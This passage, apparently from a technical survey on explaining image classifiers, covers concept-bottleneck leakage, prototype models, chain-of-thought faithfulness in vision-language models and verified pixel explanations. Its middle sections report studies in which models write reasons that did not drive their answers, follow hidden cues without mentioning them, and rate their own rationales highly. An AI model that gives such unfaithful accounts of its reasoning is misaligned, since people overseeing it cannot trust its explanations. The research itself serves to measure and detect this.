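Verghese and colleagues then tested how common the problem is. They drew 80 lists of 50 traits from CUB, trained hybrid models on them, and corrected the traits one at a time in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's loss, correcting all 50 traits helped slightly on average. But in 91.2 per cent of the orders, the model's average loss was at some point higher than with no corrections. Real users would usually stop at such a point, because few people will check 50 traits.

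An additional loss reduced the share to 51.4 per cent. If $\ell_A$ is the loss after correcting the traits in a set $A$, it penalises

$$\max\big(0,\ \ell_{A\cup\{i\}}-\ell_A\big),$$

the amount by which correcting one more trait $i$ makes the answer worse. Species accuracy stayed at about 78 per cent. The harm was usually small even before this change, with a largest increase in loss of 0.0054 on average, which the new loss cut to 0.0004. The problem was worse for trait lists that left out more of the relevant information.

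Several kinds of evidence can therefore separate benign leakage from harmful leakage. Corrections should help at every stage, including the first two or three traits a user is likely to check. Blurring the evidence for a named trait should lower its score, and the extra information should be in separate numbers that the printout can list on their own line. If the named traits give "cat" a lead of 5 and the unnamed numbers give "dog" a lead of 7, the user needs to see both. The classifier should also be tested on pictures in which the suspected extra cue has changed, such as cats without collars. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage can make corrections much less effective when new pictures differ from the training pictures, and that a head may exploit misleading cues, but treats such cues as a problem of neural networks in general.

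Saralajew and colleagues take a position between the two sides. They want researchers to find out where the additional accuracy comes from before crediting it to the traits, but they don't demand the removal of all leakage. Whether leakage is acceptable then depends on the task. The case for allowing extra information is strong when a classifier has only 22 traits to distinguish 200 kinds of bird. It is much weaker for a cat-or-dog classifier, because a handful of traits can separate the two, and a builder who finds a gap can add another trait.

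### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to pass only yes-or-no traits to the head. Scores of 0.91 and 0.97 both become 1, so the head can't use the decimals to distinguish a Siamese from a Bengal. But rounding also removes uncertainty, so a whisker score of 0.51 counts as much as one of 0.99. Nor does rounding make a score grounded, since a collar can produce a 1 as easily as slit pupils can. The bird audit found that rounding removes little information about the class if the network has already recognised the class and outputs the traits it learned for that class.

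Rounding also leaves the leak inside the network. Almudévar and colleagues measured the scores before rounding and found that models designed to pass on yes-or-no traits had no consistent advantage over ordinary concept bottleneck models. The fall in accuracy on MPI3D from 99.9 to 24.2 per cent suggests that rounding does keep leaked information from the head, but the raw scores still mix each trait with other information.

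Almudévar and colleagues prefer to penalise the extra information during training. Ideally, the trait label alone should be enough to predict the score. Under their assumptions, the penalty for a yes-or-no trait comes down to

$$\gamma\,(z-3)^2\ \text{ if the trait is present},\qquad \gamma\,(z+3)^2\ \text{ if it is absent},$$

where $z$ is the raw score and $\gamma$ sets the strength, up to a constant factor. Every cat with slit pupils should therefore get a raw score near 3, whatever its breed. This leaves less room for a code in the decimals, and it also gives users a definite value to enter when they correct a trait.

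At the strongest setting, the penalty removed all measurable leakage on MPI3D, and accuracy dropped to 24.9 per cent, about the level the traits could support. On CUB, the same setting lowered species accuracy from 77.6 to 73.5 per cent and trait accuracy from 96.3 to 95.8 per cent, but reduced the measured leak only from 3.8 to 2.4 per cent of the uncertainty about the missing traits. The weakest setting did not reduce accuracy on CUB, but it lowered the leak only to 3.4 per cent. Corrections worked best at weak and medium settings, at least when users corrected only some of the traits.

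A penalty of this kind enforces agreement with the trait labels, so its usefulness is limited by their quality. If all the slit-eyed cats in the training pictures wear collars and none of the other animals do, a slit-eye score based on the collar satisfies the penalty perfectly. A CUB score based on the species does too, because CUB's trait labels depend only on the species.

Local patches rule out some faults by restricting where the evidence can come from, since a patch that contains only a paw cannot show the collar. In the bird audit, moving from the full picture to 33-pixel patches lowered trait accuracy from 95.8 to 90.4 per cent, and 9-pixel patches lowered it to 76.2. Some traits, such as the length of a muzzle or a pattern that runs across the body, need a larger view, so the patch should be about as large as the area a person would look at. Local patches also work better when each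 picture has its own labels, which cost more to collect but make the network less likely to use the head as a substitute for the tail.

A different approach links traits to example pictures so that people can inspect what each trait means visually. In *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues, 2026), a separate program first cuts the photograph into parts, such as the eyes or the fur. The model compares each part with a set of learned prototypes, selects the most similar one and uses the yes-or-no traits listed for it. The head then computes the class from these traits.

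All the prototypes and their traits are in one table, which a person can read before the classifier handles any new picture. If only two prototypes have the trait "slit pupils", the model assigns that trait to a part of a picture exactly when it matches the part to one of those two. If one of them actually shows a bell collar, the user can see the mistake and delete the prototype or correct its traits.

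Two precautions keep the pictures accurate. Halfway through training, the program replaces every prototype with the closest part of a real training picture. The model also computes each prototype's internal vector from the picture in the table, so the vector contains only information from that picture.

Colamonaco and colleagues tested the editing on pictures of coloured digits after deliberately training the model with some wrong labels. Deleting the faulty prototypes raised trait accuracy from 92.9 to 96.9 per cent, and correcting their labels raised it from 92.8 to 97.8. On celebrity faces, the model's trait accuracy was 78.5 per cent, against 81.3 for an ordinary concept bottleneck model, and its class accuracy was one percentage point lower. On CUB, its species accuracy was 63.4 per cent, against 63.6 for the ordinary model.

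Colamonaco and colleagues did not cut the CUB photographs into parts, so each prototype shows a whole bird. Nobody can tell from the table whether "white wings" depends on the wings, the head or the branch behind the bird, which makes the CUB result less reassuring than it looks. A cat-or-dog classifier would need separate parts for the eyes, muzzle and neck before anyone could see that "slit pupils" depended on a collar. More prototypes make the model more accurate but lengthen the table that people have to check. As with ProtoPNet, someone still has to work out why the network scores two parts as similar. It would help to cover the pupils in the new picture and check whether the choice of prototype changes.

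## Written reasoning from vision-language models

A vision-language model can explain its answer without trait labels or prototypes. Suppose a user gives it the daylight photograph of the cat and asks for its reasons before its answer. It might reply, "The pupils are vertical slits and the muzzle is short. Dogs have round pupils. This is a cat." Researchers call the text before the answer a chain of thought. It reads like a person's explanation and can mention details that nobody put on a list of traits, such as a torn ear. But unlike a strict concept bottleneck model, which decides from its trait scores alone, a vision-language model still has the whole picture in its input when it produces the word "cat".

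### Why the text need not be the cause

The model generates its reply one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. It computes each token from the picture, the question and all the tokens so far. If $x$ is the picture, $q$ the question, $r$ the written reasons and $a$ the answer, the probability of the whole reply is

$$p(r,a\mid x,q)=p(r\mid x,q)\;p(a\mid x,q,r).$$

The last factor depends on both the reasons and the image, so the model can base its answer on the image alone, whatever reasons it has written.

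Suppose a bell collar alone makes the label "cat" nearly certain, and the model mentions slit pupils only because texts about cats often do. Although the model writes this reason before its answer, the reason contributes no more to the answer than a justification written afterwards. *Journey Before Destination* (Uppaal, Htut and colleagues, 2025) describes this shortcut, in which a model's internal features lead directly to the answer and the chain of thought merely justifies it.

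In other cases the text does affect the answer. If the model writes "long muzzle" by mistake, those words become part of its input and may change the answer to "dog". An experimenter can measure this effect by keeping the photograph and replacing the text with "round pupils, long muzzle". The effect is small if the probability of "cat" falls from 0.95 to 0.94, and large if it falls to 0.10.

Hiding the picture before a model chooses a label makes the label depend only on what the model has written. In *You May Speak Freely*, Lawrence, Saha and colleagues (2025) first ask a model an open question about the species in a photo, then give the same model only its written reply and a list of species to choose from. On the CUB bird dataset, Qwen2.5-VL-7B was 59.9 per cent accurate with this method, compared with 40.1 per cent when it chose from the list directly. However, the reply may simply name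 the species, so a builder would also have to delete the class names from it for the label to depend on the traits described.

### Accuracy with and without written reasons

Asking a model for reasons can change how often it answers correctly. In *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?*, Zhu, Su and Liu (2026) tested this on aircraft, flowers, cars and the cat and dog breeds of Oxford-IIIT Pets. They asked each model for either the name alone or reasons followed by the name. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

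| Model | Pets, name only | Pets, reasons first | Average of four, name only | Average of four, reasons first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 56.4 | 66.4 | 60.5 | 55.9 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 51.4 | 61.1 | 61.2 | 57.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 52.5 | 62.4 | 57.7 | 51.8 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 48.1 | 50.4 | 28.9 | 26.8 |
| InternVL3-8B | 37.6 | 42.8 | 29.3 | 25.9 |

Written reasoning lowered average accuracy, but all five models became more accurate on cats and dogs, by between 2.3 and 10 points. This contradicts Zhu and colleagues' conclusion that written reasoning lowers accuracy on all four collections. The largest loss was on cars, where Qwen2-VL-2B dropped from 82.6 to 56.8 per cent.

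The gain on pets may come more from better naming than from better perception. Zhu and colleagues asked for the breed without offering options. In *Fine-R1*, He, Geng and Peng (2026) gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B a list of breeds, and it chose correctly more than 91 per cent of the time. Many of its errors in the open-ended test were therefore probably failures to produce the breed's name, and writing a description first could help with that. Prompt wording also affects accuracy. Lawrence and colleagues found that telling models to give only the name lowered accuracy, and that forcing replies to begin with step-by-step reasoning did not consistently improve it.

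Zhu and colleagues also trained a small model with a reward for keeping its reasons within a set length, from 0–20 characters up to 60–80. Accuracy fell as the reasons grew longer, although even the longest setting has room for little more than "slit pupils, long whiskers, no long muzzle, therefore cat". Rewarding length alone may encourage padding, so the result does not prove that useful reasons lower accuracy. However, even training on reasons written by GPT-4o, a larger model, gave lower accuracy than training on answers alone.

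The pattern extends beyond classification. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Look Light, Think Heavy*, compared 12 kinds of task. Written reasoning lowered average scores by 4.6 points for locating objects and 4.8 for counting them, but raised them by 6.1 points in mathematics. They also divided long replies into ten parts and recorded where a model rechecked the picture or its own logic. Checks of logic peaked around the middle, while checks of the picture became steadily rarer. Results for video were similar in *OVO-S-Bench* (2026), where switching on a model's reasoning mode lowered accuracy by 1 point on average for questions about the current view and raised it by 3.9 points for questions that require combining frames.

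Training can reverse the loss. Fine-R1 (He et al.) is a version of Qwen2.5-VL trained to describe the picture, list likely classes and compare them before answering. Its training used 404 written examples, then reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. With four training pictures per class, the 7-billion-parameter version raised average accuracy on six image collections from 80.2 to 88.7 per cent. On pet breeds absent from the training pictures, accuracy rose from 93.4 to 96.9 per cent. Asking the untrained 3-billion-parameter model to think step by step made almost no difference (74.8 per cent against 74.7).

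Written reasoning cannot account for all of this improvement. A rival model trained by reinforcement learning to answer without reasons was 10 points less accurate on new classes, but Fine-R1 had also trained on pairs of similar pictures from different classes. The improvement also does not show that Fine-R1's reasons are true. A larger model wrote the 404 examples after being given the correct class, so they may teach Fine-R1 to recite a breed's typical traits. Training barely changed the image information inside the model. A simple classifier that predicted bird species from the model's internal vectors scored 84.3 per cent before training and 85.0 per cent after. He and colleagues conclude that Fine-R1 makes better use of knowledge it already had.

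All these classifiers are small. *AstroAlertBench* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested much larger ones on sorting 1,500 telescope alerts into five classes, such as asteroid and supernova. With reasoning mode on, Claude Opus 4.7 improved from 48.9 to 60.6 per cent and GPT-5.4 from 43.7 to 51.1. The smallest model, Qwen3.5-4B, fell from 22.3 to 8.4. So the losses in small models may not carry over to large ones. But each alert came with 19 measurements and three tiny images, and reasoning may have helped mainly with the measurements. Every model also had to write a scientific rationale in both modes, so the test measured the effect of extra reasoning and had no condition without written reasons.

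A stricter format may reduce accuracy somewhat, even for a good model. In *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone*, Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) gave four models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, a few labelled example pictures and a new one to classify. Accuracy was 93.8 per cent for the label alone and fell step by step to 90.1 per cent as the required explanation became more formal, ending with statements in a logical language. The drop is about 15 correct answers out of 416 per format. A program can check whether a logical statement follows from the listed features, but not whether those features are in the picture.

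### Testing the statements about the picture

The first step in checking a chain of thought is to separate perception statements, which a reader can compare with the photograph, from inferences. "The pupils are vertical slits" and "the muzzle is short" are perception statements, while "dogs have round pupils" and "this is a cat" are inferences.

Uppaal and colleagues have a second vision-language model, the judge, do this work. The judge first describes the picture in detail. It then splits the chain of thought into sentences, labels each one as perception or reasoning, and marks every perception sentence as true or false to the picture. The result is

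$$\text{error rate}=\frac{\text{false perception sentences}}{\text{all perception sentences}}.$$

The cat in the dim room has wide oval pupils, so the example reply describes them wrongly. If the judge counts the pupils and muzzle separately, one of the reply's two perception sentences is false, an error rate of 50 per cent. Uppaal and colleagues call this measure visual faithfulness, but it only checks whether the described features are in the image, not whether the model used them.

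A model can describe an image correctly and still answer wrongly, or answer correctly after a false description. On MMVP, a test of fine visual differences, the descriptions from ThinkLite-VL, a 7-billion-parameter model, had an error rate of 8.4 per cent, but only 35.0 per cent of its answers were right. On the perception questions of another test, MMEvalPro, the error rate was 13.4 per cent, but 78.7 per cent of the answers were right.

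Uppaal and colleagues also used the check to correct replies as the model wrote them. When the detector, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judged a perception sentence false, the model rewrote it with an instruction to look at the picture, then continued its reply. On MMVP, the error rate fell from 8.4 to 1.7 per cent and accuracy rose from 35.0 to 39.7 per cent. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B as the detector, the error rate fell to 2.1 per cent, but accuracy dropped to 32.0 per cent. Of the 5,532 sentences flagged in the experiment, 2,217 still failed the check after three attempts. A system for cats and dogs could leave such sentences out of its printed explanation.

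Wrong answers often come with faulty visual evidence. In *OVO-S-Bench*, a judge sorted the errors of eight models that write out their reasoning. For three of the models, 60 to 80 per cent of the faulty reasoning chains either described something the video did not show or relied on general knowledge without citing anything visible.

### Altering the picture or the text

To test faithfulness, the experimenter has to change something and check whether the answer also changes. The table shows how to interpret four possible results for the cat-or-dog task.

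| Change | Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Cover the cat's pupils | The text still reports slit pupils | The statement does not depend on the pupils |
| Replace the text with "round pupils, long muzzle" | The answer becomes "dog" | The text affects the answer, even against the picture |
| Replace the text with "round pupils, long muzzle" | The answer stays "cat" | The model ignored the text or corrected it from the picture |
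| Put the bell collar on a dog | The answer becomes "cat" and the text mentions only pupils | The stated reasons leave out the collar |

The third result is ambiguous. If the answer stays the same despite a false text, the text may have no effect on the answer, or the model may have checked the picture again, which is what a user would want. Covering the eyes in the picture as well helps to distinguish these explanations, since the model then can't use the pupils.

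Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, ran such tests on DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, two models that can zoom in while they reason. The model specifies a rectangle, such as one around a cat's eyes, a program returns the enlarged crop, and the model continues its text with the crop as added input. In one test, GPT-4o inserted a single mistake into the text, such as a wrong colour taken from the answer options. In the other, a program left the text unchanged but replaced the crop with a part of the picture that barely overlapped it.

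On V\* Bench, which asks about small objects in large pictures, the wrong text lowered DeepEyes' accuracy by 13.1 points and the wrong crop lowered it by 1.0. Pixel-Reasoner's accuracy fell by 8.2 points with the wrong text and 1.6 with the wrong crop. On two collections of even larger pictures, the wrong text lowered accuracy by 3 to 13 points, and the wrong crop changed average accuracy by less than one point in either direction. None of these average crop effects was statistically significant.

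Liu and colleagues conclude that the models largely ignore the visual evidence in their reasoning, but their experiment supports a narrower claim. The full picture remained in the input, so a model given the wrong crop could still find the object there. The text also stayed the same, so it might already have contained what the model had read from the right crop. If the text states that the pupils are slits, replacing the crop of the eyes with one of a paw removes little information. The experiment does show that including a zoomed-in picture of the eyes in an explanation doesn't prove that the answer depended on that picture.

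DeepEyes answered 89 per cent of the V\* Bench questions correctly with its written reasoning unchanged, and still answered about three quarters correctly after GPT-4o inserted a mistake into that reasoning. The answers therefore did not simply follow the text, and some of those that were still correct may have come directly from the image.

The crops often lacked the evidence. When Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o only the crops, it could answer the question for 59.4 per cent of DeepEyes' replies and 41.0 per cent of Pixel-Reasoner's, although the two models had answered 89.0 and 87.4 per cent of the questions correctly. The researchers then trained a model, rewarding it for choosing small crops that let another model answer the question. The share of replies with sufficient crops rose to 75.9 per cent, and giving the model the wrong crop now lowered its V\* Bench score by a statistically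 significant 3.7 points. The wrong crop still did not turn most of its answers from right to wrong.

### Another model as the judge

A judge model can check thousands of replies without anyone labelling the pictures first. It can also check traits that aren't on any list. But the judge's mistakes make the test less accurate, and the judge may make the same mistakes as the model being tested. For example, a judge that associates cats with slit pupils may confirm them in a picture of a cat in a dim room, where the cat's pupils would be wide.

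Uppaal and colleagues compared judges with two human annotators, both co-authors, on 300 replies. The best judge, Claude 4 Sonnet, reached a correlation of 0.93 for the number of perception sentences but only 0.69 for the number of false ones. A weaker judge, LLaVA-NeXT, reached 0.45 for false ones. These correlations compare totals for each reply. If the judge rejects only the sentence about the pupils and a person rejects only the one about the whiskers, both count one error and appear to agree. A builder who wants to correct individual sentences needs to measure agreement sentence by sentence.

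The error detector, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 97.8 out of 100 at finding false sentences. The reference labels came from Claude 4 Sonnet, a closely related model, so part of that score may reflect the two models' tendency to make similar judgments.

Scores also depend on the judge's instructions. Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o and people whether the crops in V\* Bench replies supported the answers, and the two agreed on about 90 per cent of replies. But GPT-4o found support in 26 per cent of Pixel-Reasoner's replies with one set of instructions and 38 per cent with another. Gemini 3.1 Pro found support in 25 per cent, and people in 37 per cent. The model trained to produce useful crops still had the highest average under every judge and set of instructions. Judges are therefore more reliable for comparing two versions of a system than for certifying what percentage of its statements are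 true.

Letting a model grade its own rationales is a much weaker check. In Chen and colleagues' astronomy test, 11 of the 13 model configurations passed more than 90 per cent of their own rationales. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave itself an average of 4.89 out of 5 but classified 41.9 per cent of the alerts correctly.

### Cues that go unmentioned

A chain of thought can leave out what influenced the answer, even if every sentence in it is true. In *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025) gave models misleading cues in the text or the image. The models, including those trained to reason, rarely mentioned subtle image cues, but they mentioned explicit text cues more often. In some chains, the reasoning was correct but then switched abruptly to another answer, which may be a sign that something unstated influenced it.

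Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What They Say*, measured how often models follow such cues and how often they mention them. In one task, models had to name a polygon's colour. The experimenters added marks to the picture that indicated a wrong option, and in some versions they also added a written hint for that option. The polygon stayed in view and kept its colour. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 50 scenes that it had solved without cues.

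| Misleading cue | Followed and mentioned | Followed without mention | Not followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks in the picture | 4 | 40 | 6 |
| Marks and written hint | 43 | 6 | 1 |

Adding the written hint made the explanations look more honest, because far fewer errors went unexplained, but the model made more errors. The explanations were also incomplete. Of the 49 for wrong answers with both cues, 35 mentioned only the written hint, and only eight mentioned the marks in the picture. An auditor who checks only whether the text mentions some influence would miss most of the visual influence.

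Using scenes that the model had already solved makes the test less likely to confuse a hard question with an unfaithful explanation. *When to Call an Apple Red* (2026) points out that tests with a known correct answer can make this mistake. A model may follow a hint because it cannot see the answer. The cues are still artificial. A mark that recommends an option differs from a collar that happened to appear with cats in the training pictures, so the 88 per cent who would seem to be "fooled" here is not an estimate for cues like the collar.

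Asking the model to disclose its evidence does not reliably stop cues from influencing its answer. Rahimiakbar and colleagues told Qwen2.5-VL-7B to state its visual evidence and acknowledge any cues. On 40 polygon scenes with both cues, unexplained errors fell from six to zero, but the model still chose the wrong option 39 times. On everyday photographs with recoloured objects, the same instruction raised the share of answers that followed the cues from 83.1 to 95.4 per cent.

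## Proving which pixels are enough for the decision

For a small classifier, a program can prove that certain pixels are enough for the decision. This means that as long as those pixels keep their values, no combination of small changes to the others can alter the class. The proof covers infinitely many altered pictures, whereas a test covers only the alterations tried, and LIME only samples some.

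### Sufficient and contrastive sets

Let $y(x)$ be the class of a picture $x$. For a set of pixels $A$ and a perturbation radius $\varepsilon$, let $B_A^{\varepsilon}(x)$ be all the pictures in which each pixel value in $A$ differs from $x$ by at most $\varepsilon$ and every other pixel is unchanged. A set $E$ is sufficient if

$$y(x')=y(x)\quad\text{for every } x'\in B^{\varepsilon}_{\overline{E}}(x),$$

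where $\overline{E}$ stands for the pixels outside $E$. Papers also call $E$ an abductive explanation or a robust explanation. A set $C$ is contrastive if

$$y(x')\neq y(x)\quad\text{for at least one } x'\in B^{\varepsilon}_{C}(x).$$

The altered picture $x'$ is then a counterexample, or counterfactual. A set of pixels is sufficient exactly when the pixels outside it do not form a contrastive set. Every sufficient set therefore shares at least one pixel with every contrastive set. Otherwise, all the pixels of the contrastive set would be free to vary, and changing them could alter the class.

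Take a toy picture of three grey pixels, each with a brightness of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The classifier computes the lead of "cat" over "dog" as

$$4x_1+2x_2+2x_3-3.5,$$

which is 0.5 here, so it answers "cat". With $\varepsilon=0.1$, darkening pixel 1 can lower the lead by 0.4, and darkening pixel 2 or pixel 3 can lower it by 0.2. Fixing pixel 1 is therefore sufficient, because the other two can remove only 0.4 between them. Fixing pixels 2 and 3 is also sufficient, because pixel 1 can remove only 0.4 by itself. Fixing pixel 2 alone is not, because pixels 1 and 3 together can remove 0.6. Those two pixels form a contrastive set.

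A sufficient set is minimal if leaving out any one of its pixels would lose the guarantee. It is minimum if no other sufficient set has fewer pixels. In the toy picture, {1} and {2, 3} are both minimal, but only {1} is minimum. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) use a similar example with three features in *FAME*. Most programs look for a minimal set because finding a minimum one often takes too much computation for large networks and pictures, as Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022) point out in *VERIX*.

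The perturbation radius changes the explanation as well as the strength of the guarantee:

| ε | Minimal sufficient sets for the toy picture |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | the empty set |
| 0.1 | {1} and {2, 3} |
| 0.2 | {1, 2} and {1, 3} |
| 0.3 | {1, 2, 3} |

At a radius of $\varepsilon = 0.05$, no permitted change can alter the class, so there is nothing to explain and the user has to choose a larger radius. At $\varepsilon = 0.3$, changing any single pixel can alter the class, so the explanation is the entire image. A claim such as "these 200 pixels are enough" is therefore meaningful only if it states the value of $\varepsilon$.

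### How a network verifier works

To establish that a set is sufficient, a network verifier has to show that the lead of the predicted class over every other class stays positive throughout a region. Suppose that only one pixel may vary, by an amount $d$ between −0.1 and 0.1, and that the network computes the lead of "cat" over "dog" as

$$0.04-\mathrm{ReLU}(d)+\mathrm{ReLU}(2d).$$

The lead never falls below 0.04. It is exactly 0.04 if $d$ is negative, because both ReLU terms are then 0, and $0.04+d$ if $d$ is positive. The verifier has to prove this without trying every value of $d$.

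The quickest method bounds each term separately. The first ReLU is at most 0.1 and the second is at least 0, so the lead is at least $0.04-0.1+0=-0.06$. This bound is correct but too loose to prove that the lead stays positive, because it combines the worst value of the first term, which requires $d=0.1$, with the worst value of the second, which requires $d \le 0$.

Linear bounds are tighter because they keep track of $d$. Within this range, $\mathrm{ReLU}(d)$ is at most $0.5d+0.05$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(2d)$ is at least $0.5d$. Putting these into the formula gives

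$$0.04-(0.5d+0.05)+0.5d=-0.01.$$

CROWN-family verifiers propagate such bounds through the network layer by layer. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) describes one of them, α,β-CROWN, as the state of the art.

Since −0.01 is still below zero, the verifier splits the problem in two according to the sign of a ReLU's input. If $d$ is zero or more, both ReLUs output their inputs unchanged, and the lead is $0.04+d$. If $d$ is negative, both output 0, and the lead is 0.04. The lead is positive in both cases, which completes the proof. This method is called branch and bound.

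In a real network, splitting on one ReLU usually settles few of the others, so the verifier has to keep splitting. With 20 undecided ReLUs there can be about a million cases. The general problem is NP-hard, and the number of cases in branch and bound can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

The verifier also searches for a counterexample by starting from a picture in the region and repeatedly adjusting the free pixels in the direction that lowers the lead. If it finds a picture with a different class, the fixed pixels are not enough for the decision, and the verifier can stop. A query ends in a proof, a counterexample or a timeout.

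### Removing features one at a time

The deletion algorithm builds a sufficient set from such queries. It starts with every feature fixed and goes through them in order. For each feature, it uses the verifier to check whether the class can change when that feature and all previously freed features vary together. If the verifier proves that the class cannot change, the algorithm frees the feature. If there is a counterexample, the feature stays fixed and becomes part of the explanation.

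If every query ends in a proof or a counterexample, the explanation is minimal. The algorithm kept each feature in the explanation because varying it along with the features already freed produced a counterexample. The algorithm may have freed more features since then, but this only enlarges the region of allowed inputs, so the counterexample still lies inside it.

In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban go through an example with nine features. The network classifies breast cancer data instead of pictures, and each feature may change by up to 0.6. Two queries reach the time limit, and the result depends on what the algorithm does about them:

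| Feature | If a timeout fixes the feature | If a timeout leaves the feature free |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | proof, freed | proof, freed |
| 6 | counterexample, kept | counterexample, kept |
| 7 | timeout, kept | timeout, marked "unknown" |
| 8 | proof, freed | counterexample, kept |
| 9 | timeout, kept | counterexample, kept |

The middle column follows the standard definition and gives the explanation {6, 7, 9}. The guarantee is sound, because the verifier has proved that the other six features can vary together. But the explanation may be too large, since features 7 and 9 are included only because the verifier timed out.

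The right-hand column uses De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban's revised definition. Feature 7 goes into a separate group of unknowns and keeps varying in later queries. The larger region makes counterexamples easier to find, and the verifier now finds one for feature 8 and one for feature 9. The explanation is {6, 8, 9} plus the unknown feature 7, and the proof covers changes to features 1 to 5.

This version has four features instead of three, even though the standard run had already proved feature 8 unnecessary when 6, 7 and 9 stay fixed. But it separates the features with a demonstrated effect from the one the verifier could not resolve. Each counterexample also yields a contrastive set. For example, the one for feature 8 shows that changing features 1 to 5, 7 and 8 together can change the class. If the verifier never times out, there are no unknowns and the two definitions agree.

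Even without timeouts, the order of testing affects how many pixels the algorithm keeps. In the three-pixel picture with $\varepsilon=0.1$, an algorithm that starts with pixel 1 frees it and then has to keep pixels 2 and 3. One that starts with pixel 2 frees both 2 and 3 and keeps only pixel 1.

### VeriX, VeriX+ and FaVeX

Wu, Wu and Barrett's system, VeriX, applies the deletion algorithm to images. It tests pixels in an order based on how sensitive the output is to each one, and it returns a counterexample for every pixel it keeps. For a handwritten "2", the explanation included parts of the empty background as well as the strokes. Wu and colleagues suggest that the network has to check that certain places are empty, because a stroke there could make the digit a "0" or a "3". Similarly, the absence of a long muzzle is a reason for "cat".

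Testing pixels one at a time takes 784 queries for a picture from MNIST, a dataset of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. VeriX+, the successor to VeriX, tests pixels in batches. If the verifier proves that a whole batch can vary without changing the decision, one query excludes all its pixels from the explanation. Otherwise, VeriX+ halves the batch and tries again.

FaVeX, the algorithm from *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, also starts with batches. Once a batch has shrunk to one pixel and the proof still fails, it switches to single pixels, because further batches rarely succeed after that point. Consecutive queries differ by only a few pixels, so FaVeX also starts branch and bound from the previous query's case splits. To look for a counterexample, it takes the altered picture that came closest to changing the class in the previous query and varies only the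 newly added pixel.

On small networks, these changes make explanations much faster to compute. For a network with 100 activations (ReLU units) and GTSRB, a collection of traffic sign pictures, an explanation took 688 seconds one pixel at a time, 477 seconds with batches and 30 seconds with FaVeX. All three methods kept 287 pixels on average. The pixel order also had a large effect on the size of the explanation. In another test on traffic signs, FaVeX kept 352 pixels with its own order and 737 with VeriX's.

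The larger networks had about 25,000 and 230,000 activations. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban used FaVeX to compute explanations for them under both definitions, limiting each query to 60 seconds. CIFAR-10, the harder collection, contains 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, including cats and dogs.

| Activations | Pictures | Definition | Pixels in the explanation | Pixels with a counterfactual | Time per picture |
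|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | CIFAR-10 | Standard | 461 | 0 | 2 h 30 min |
| 25,000 | CIFAR-10 | Revised | 462 | 210 | 19 min |
| 230,000 | MNIST | Standard | 452 | 0 | 3 h 59 min |
| 230,000 | MNIST | Revised | 457 | 207 | 1 h 14 min |
| 230,000 | CIFAR-10 | Standard | 731 | 0 | 7 h 5 min |
| 230,000 | CIFAR-10 | Revised | 733 | 467 | 1 h 49 min |

The standard explanations contain no counterfactuals, so every pixel in them is there because of a timeout. The revised definition provides evidence that many of the pixels matter, though it does not make the explanations smaller. With this definition, the largest test on CIFAR-10 produced counterfactuals for 467 of the 733 pixels and left 266 unknown. These counterfactuals also change other pixels, so they do not show that any of the 467 could alter the class by itself.

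The figures for the largest network are averages over three pictures, and those for the smaller one are averages over ten. Most of the time saved on CIFAR-10 comes from the revised definition rather than the faster algorithm. With that definition, testing the pixels one at a time took 6,869 seconds on the largest network, and FaVeX took 6,533 seconds, about 5 per cent less.

Even the revised explanation keeps almost three quarters of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 photograph. In a picture of a cat, those pixels could easily cover the whole animal and much of the room. The explanation is more useful on MNIST, because the pixels with counterfactuals can show how one digit might turn into another.

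### Freeing many pixels with one certificate

A program that tests each pixel separately cannot safely free every one that passes. In the three-pixel picture with $\varepsilon=0.1$, pixels 1 and 2 can each vary safely alone, but together they can lower the lead by 0.6 and change the class. FAME therefore adds up the pixels' worst effects before freeing any of them.

For each rival class $i$, linear bounds put an upper limit on how far its score can exceed the score of the predicted class. Let $b_i$ be this limit with all pixels at their original values, and let $c_{ij}$ be the most that pixel $j$ can add to it. FAME can free all the pixels in a set $A$ at once if

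$$b_i+\sum_{j\in A}c_{ij}\le 0\quad\text{for every rival class } i.$$

The quantity $-b_i$ works like a budget that the freed pixels must not exceed. With more than two classes, finding the largest affordable set is itself a hard problem, so FAME uses a simple rule. It repeatedly picks the pixel that uses the smallest share of the tightest budget. If we rename the classes in the example that Boumazouza and colleagues give, a picture of a cat has a budget of 10 against "dog" and 20 against "fox":

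| Pixel | Cost against "dog" | Cost against "fox" | Larger share of a budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 8 | 40% |
| B | 7 | 4 | 70% |
| C | 3 | 3 | 30% |

FAME frees C and then A, which brings the costs to 5 and 11. Also freeing B would raise the cost against "dog" to 12, so B stays fixed.

The bounds are loose if they are computed with all the pixels allowed to vary. FAME therefore computes them over the set of pictures in which at most $m$ pixels vary, and frees no more than $m$ pixels in that round. This is valid because the set includes every picture that differs only in the freed pixels. FAME then recomputes the bounds with the freed pixels varying and looks for more pixels to free. At the end, it tests the remaining pixels with the same type of bounds.

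Boumazouza and colleagues compared FAME with VeriX+ on four networks. The radius was 0.05 for the digits and 0.01 for the traffic signs.

| Network | VeriX+: pixels kept | VeriX+: seconds | FAME: pixels kept | FAME: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 280 | 13.9 | 225 | 8.8 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 160 | 56.7 | 122 | 5.6 |
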